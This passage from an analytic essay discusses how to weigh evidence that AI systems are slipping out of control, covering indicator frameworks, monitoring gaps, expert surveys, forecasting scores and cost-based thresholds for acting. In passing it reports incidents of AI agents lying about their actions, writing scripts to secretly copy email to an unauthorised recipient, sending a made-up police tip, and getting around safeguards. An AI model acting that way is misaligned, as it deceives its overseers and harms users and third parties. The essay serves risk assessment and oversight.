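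In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the Replit case would stay below Level 4 because recovery was possible. This test is clearer than the list of criteria, and the framework would be easier to use if it began with this test.

The Replit case also shows why counting indicators can exaggerate the evidence. The agent's false account of what it had done was deception, but calling it self-preservation or scheming requires a guess about the agent's motive. If each of the three labels had a likelihood ratio of 2 and an analyst treated them as independent, the case would multiply the odds by 8. Because the labels all describe the same behaviour, it should multiply them by about 2.

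Heavier use alone can also raise the level, because the scale doesn't measure incidents per task. Some of the indications are also weak. For example, the report treats security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files as goal misgeneralisation, but gives no comparable figure for code written by people.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and present no test of the framework's accuracy. They compare it to Britain's terrorism threat levels and other established scales, but these comparisons show only that officials find such scales convenient. Researchers could easily test the framework by having several teams independently assign levels to the same file of incidents and measuring how often they agreed. It would take longer to find out whether more harm follows a higher level. Until then, the list of indicators is a useful guide to what to watch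 for, but the levels are too vague to trigger decisions.

An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes a test that doesn't require guessing an AI system's motives. Under this test, control of an operation has failed if the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain the system's unauthorised actions in the time available. Armed forces could check this in drills by ordering an agent to stop and checking independent records to see whether it did. Outside a drill, the test detects a failure only after it has happened. Even developers are often unsure of a system's motives. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected this was a side effect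 of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

### When no warning means little

The absence of a warning sign is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the sign. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (December 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had fallen behind AI's capabilities, even though companies had quickly locked down their agents after that summer's incidents.

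Developers and testers can contain an incident quickly once they notice it, but noticing it can take months. The UK AI Security Institute isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers during a test in July, according to Eurasia Review. But when one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, nobody detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

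Seeing no rise in incidents is much weaker evidence when detection is poor. In the earlier table, the absence of a rise in blocked commands had a likelihood ratio of 0.375, which lowered the probability from 40% to 20%. That assumed the monitor would always notice a rise. If it would notice only one time in ten, the chance of seeing nothing is 93% under the first hypothesis and 98% under the second. The ratio becomes 0.95, and the probability falls only to 39%. So an organisation that wants to be reassured by quiet periods has to measure how good its monitoring is, for example by planting fake incidents and counting how many its staff find.

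### Indices, panels and forecasting questions

Using likelihood ratios means estimating many probabilities, so organisations often use simpler summaries. A composite index, such as the insurer's index of AI incidents, averages several series into one number, and the result depends on the weights. Suppose that in one year disobedience per task doubles, complaints halve and lawsuits stay the same. If disobedience gets 50% of the weight and the other two get 25% each, the index rises by 38%. If complaints get 60% and the other two get 20% each, it falls by 10%. An index can also hide the most important change, because a fall in complaints can offset a rise in disobedience without helping anyone whose agent has become less obedient. Publishing the separate series alongside the index reduces this problem.

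Expert panels can consider evidence that doesn't fit into any series, and they can declare phases of a risk, as Abraham and colleagues proposed. A panel's answers depend on who takes part. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked in government. They invited 350 people through their professional networks and took suggestions from participants, and they warn that the sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI important.

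The survey was unusual and useful in asking how much risk respondents would tolerate as well as how likely they thought a catastrophe was. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that killed at least 10 million people. 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would question pursuing American leadership in AI. This is good evidence that many experienced officials are uneasy, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself. People in the same profession read the same reports, so their 111 opinions are not independent and should count as far fewer than 111 separate signals.

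A panel's answers also go out of date. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Asking the same people again would show how much their views changed over the summer, but not whether they were right to change them.

A forecasting question, such as "Will the observatory record more than 400 incidents in any month before July 2027?", calls for the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a certain date. Unlike an index or an opinion, a forecast can be checked against what happens. This is commonly done with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 78% scores 0.05 if the event happens and 0.61 if it doesn't.

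The main weakness is that an event precise enough to score may be a poor substitute for the risk. For example, the observatory's count could pass 400 incidents because it added new search terms. Scoring also takes a long time to show which forecaster is better when events are rare. If one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unlikely disasters and another gives 5%, the first expects about one to happen and the second expects about five. Even after all 100 deadlines have passed, the result may not clearly favour either forecaster.

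These methods work better together. A panel can choose the indicators and decide what each hypothesis predicts, and forecasters can then give probabilities for the next readings. Without these forecasts, the panel's opinions would go untested. An index is the least useful of the three for deciding whether to act, because averaging mixes indicators that distinguish the hypotheses with those that don't.

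### How high must the probability be?

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the risk is real, and averts a loss of L if it is real. If p is the probability that the risk is real, the measure averts a loss of p × L on average. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ L

In a hypothetical case, suspending coding agents' access to live databases for three months would cost businesses $2 million and, if agents really are becoming less obedient, avert $10 million in losses. The suspension is justified if there is more than a 20% chance that they are. At 78%, it would avert an average of $7.8 million, but at 18% it would avert $1.8 million, which is less than it costs. The decision therefore depends on whether the five signals had separate origins. The table comparing the two hypotheses gives exactly 20%, where the costs and benefits are equal.

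L includes only the loss that the measure would avert, which is often much less than the total harm. It also shrinks with time. If an agency waits for better evidence and half the damage happens in the meantime, the suspension averts $5 million and the threshold rises to 40%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new evidence is likely to be good enough to make up for the delay.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. If a measure is justified when it costs less than the expected loss it would avert, a 5% probability is enough to justify any measure that costs less than a twentieth of that loss. That probably includes better monitoring and emergency planning, which RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends. Whether it includes stopping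 AI development depends on how much stopping would cost and whether it would work.

The rule becomes less reliable when L, the possible loss, is enormous. If L is the end of civilisation, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any sacrifice. But nobody can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion with the kinds of evidence this field has. The same reasoning could also justify opposite measures if each had a tiny chance of preventing disaster.

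### Small measures first

An agency doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and suspending everything. Cheaper measures have lower thresholds, as in this invented example.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the risk is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record blocked deletions and run new models on old tasks | $0.1 million | $2 million | 5% |
| Require confirmation before bulk deletions | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |
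| Suspend access to live databases for three months | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |

At 18%, the first two measures are justified and the suspension isn't. But the measures overlap. If confirmation prompts already avert $5 million of the $10 million, the suspension can avert only the other $5 million. Its threshold then rises to 40%, so a cheap early measure can remove the need for an expensive one later.

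Acting early is especially attractive if the danger grows quickly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, companies may already have deployed the systems at scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to intervene. Early action is also more attractive if the measure can be reversed, because a mistake then does less harm. If the alarm turns out to be false, a suspension that ends at a one-month review does a third as much harm as one that runs for three months. But some harm outlasts the measure, since a small company that fails during a suspension won't reopen when the agency lifts it.

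Low thresholds make false alarms unavoidable. If an agency acts whenever the probability is just above 20%, the risk won't have been rising in about four out of five cases. Acting is still correct under the rule, because the harm prevented in the fifth case outweighs the losses from acting unnecessarily in the other four, but the public may think the agency is usually wrong.

The cost of a false alarm also includes some of the benefit of later warnings, because people start to ignore them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that someone has to check every alert from an AI monitoring system, so the work grows with the number of alerts. If confirmation prompts appear so often that half the users click through without reading, the prompts avert $2.5 million in losses instead of $5 million. The probability needed to justify the prompts then doubles to 20%, so a probability of 18% is no longer enough.

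### Why the threshold should come first

A company that is about to launch a product has a strong incentive to conclude that the evidence falls just short of the threshold for action. If the threshold is 20% and the estimate comes out at 25%, someone can argue that the suspension would really cost $3 million, which raises the threshold to 30%. Campaigners can argue for a lower threshold in the same way. Each argument may be reasonable, but people who already know the estimate will look harder for arguments that lead to the result they want.

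People's interpretation of an event can also change. The Indian Express observes that people first discussed the summer's incidents as agents finding ways around safeguards, and later cited the same class of behaviour as evidence that advanced AI may become difficult to control. Further disclosures may have justified the change. But unless people said beforehand what would count as evidence of lost control, nobody can tell whether the evidence changed or only the standard for judging it.

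Few such statements exist. Respondents to the national security survey widely agreed that the United States has few clear thresholds or mechanisms for acting on an identified risk.

A usable plan would name the data source, the probability at which each measure begins, the person who decides, and the date the measure ends unless renewed. It should also say how to count signals that share an origin, since that rule alone can move the estimate from 78% to 18%. Whoever sets the threshold chooses how many false alarms to accept in return for an earlier warning, as with the alarm level on a CUSUM chart. They can revise it when they learn more about the consequences of false alarms and late warnings, as long as they publish the reason and make the change before the next figures arrive.
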